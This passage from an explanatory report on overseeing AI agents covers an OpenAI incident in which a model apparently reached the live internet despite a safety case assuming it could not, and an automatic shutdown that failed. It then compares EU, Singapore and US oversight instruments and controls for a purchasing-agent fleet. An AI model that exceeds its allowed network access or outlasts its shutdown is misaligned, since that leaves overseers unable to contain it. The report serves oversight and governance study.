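Detection therefore took half the time OpenAI had set as its goal, but stopping the agent took about five times the half hour that the rule allows for severe alerts. Neither article explains the delay or says whether OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, in which case having that safeguard weakened the human response. A drill could have revealed the fault in the shutdown before the incident.

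OpenAI's leaders then applied the same burden of proof to a much larger decision. They paused training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models until staff had confirmed the repair and attacked the system to look for other gaps. OpenAI admitted that its safety case for the exercise had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It added a second layer of network blocking and limited web requests to approved sites.

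A single incident is not enough to judge how well the rule works overall. OpenAI has not published how many severe alerts it has had, how many led to a pause or how many of those pauses were unnecessary. Alerts that staff handled correctly within half an hour would attract little attention, so the public record probably makes the rule look worse than it is. The rule's drawbacks are somewhat clearer. Help Net Security reports that the wider security measures required substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research, and that many Astra workloads were still waiting in August for OpenAI to upgrade their environments.

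### Binding duties and voluntary advice

The EU's AI Act contains the main binding duties on human oversight, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

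These duties do not yet apply. Telukunta and colleagues give August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed it in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and judging creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Most purchasing agents would not be covered even then, because ordering parts is not among the listed uses. Other laws already apply, such as EU data protection law if the agents handle personal data about suppliers' staff. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not published guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

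Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary but more specific about agents. It advises companies to give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs. It also recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, for unusual behaviour and at any other point the user defines. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed to the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, which sets research priorities and is explicitly not a policy document. A companion report lists ten principles for agents, including human oversight and the ability to interrupt an agent. It divides responsibility between developers, users and cloud providers, but hardly divides it between the levels inside a company.

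The White House Accord of September 2026, which six technology companies signed, is also voluntary and has no legal force. Its commitments mostly concern the top of the organisation.

| Instrument | Force | Operational level | Management level | Strategic level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | Means to understand, override and stop the system | Little specific | Nothing specific |
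| AI Act, Article 26 | As above | Trained overseers with authority | Monitoring, logs, suspension of use | Nothing specific |
| Singapore's framework | Advice | Minimal permissions; approval at defined points | An identity and a responsible person for each agent | Limits on risk before agents go live |
| Singapore Consensus, companion report | Advice | Ability to interrupt and reverse actions | Audit records; checks for drift | Little specific |
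| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment by its signatories | Little specific | Internal controls | External auditor; board committee |

A company could meet every binding duty in this table and still have a board that knows nothing about its agents. For American companies, the directors' duty of oversight under state corporate law is a stronger legal reason to inform the board.

### Which controls have evidence behind them

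Few of these controls have been tested on AI agents in controlled experiments. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands is the main exception, and it covered only programming work. Spending limits and emergency stops have a long record in share trading, where they have prevented some losses but not others. Hospitals have used cumulative-sum tests for years, but results with language models are weak.

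Least privilege, separation of duties and independent audits are established practice in computer security or accounting. They will probably help with agents too, although nobody seems to have measured by how much. Agent registers, error budgets for decisions, lists of reserved tasks and rehearsed shutdowns are so far recommendations with little or no published data on results. The table applies the controls to the purchasing fleet.

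| Failure | Level that can detect it | Control | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful order | Operational | Minimal permissions, automatic checks, approval for orders that cannot be cancelled | Tests on programming agents only | Orders that look normal to anyone without outside knowledge |
| Overpriced orders rise from 1.0% to 1.2% | Management | Cumulative-sum test with a fixed baseline; error budget | Test proven in hospitals; budget only recommended for agents | Errors that the company discovers weeks later |
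| One supplier's share reaches 70% | Strategic, until it sets a limit; then management or software | Cap of 40% in the purchasing system | Only recommended | Two suppliers that depend on the same factory; a cap that is out of date |
| Agents commit too much money within hours | Operational | Limit of 2.5 million euros an hour; pre-authorised stop | Long use in trading; OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026 | Purchases outside the system; cheap contracts with costly terms |
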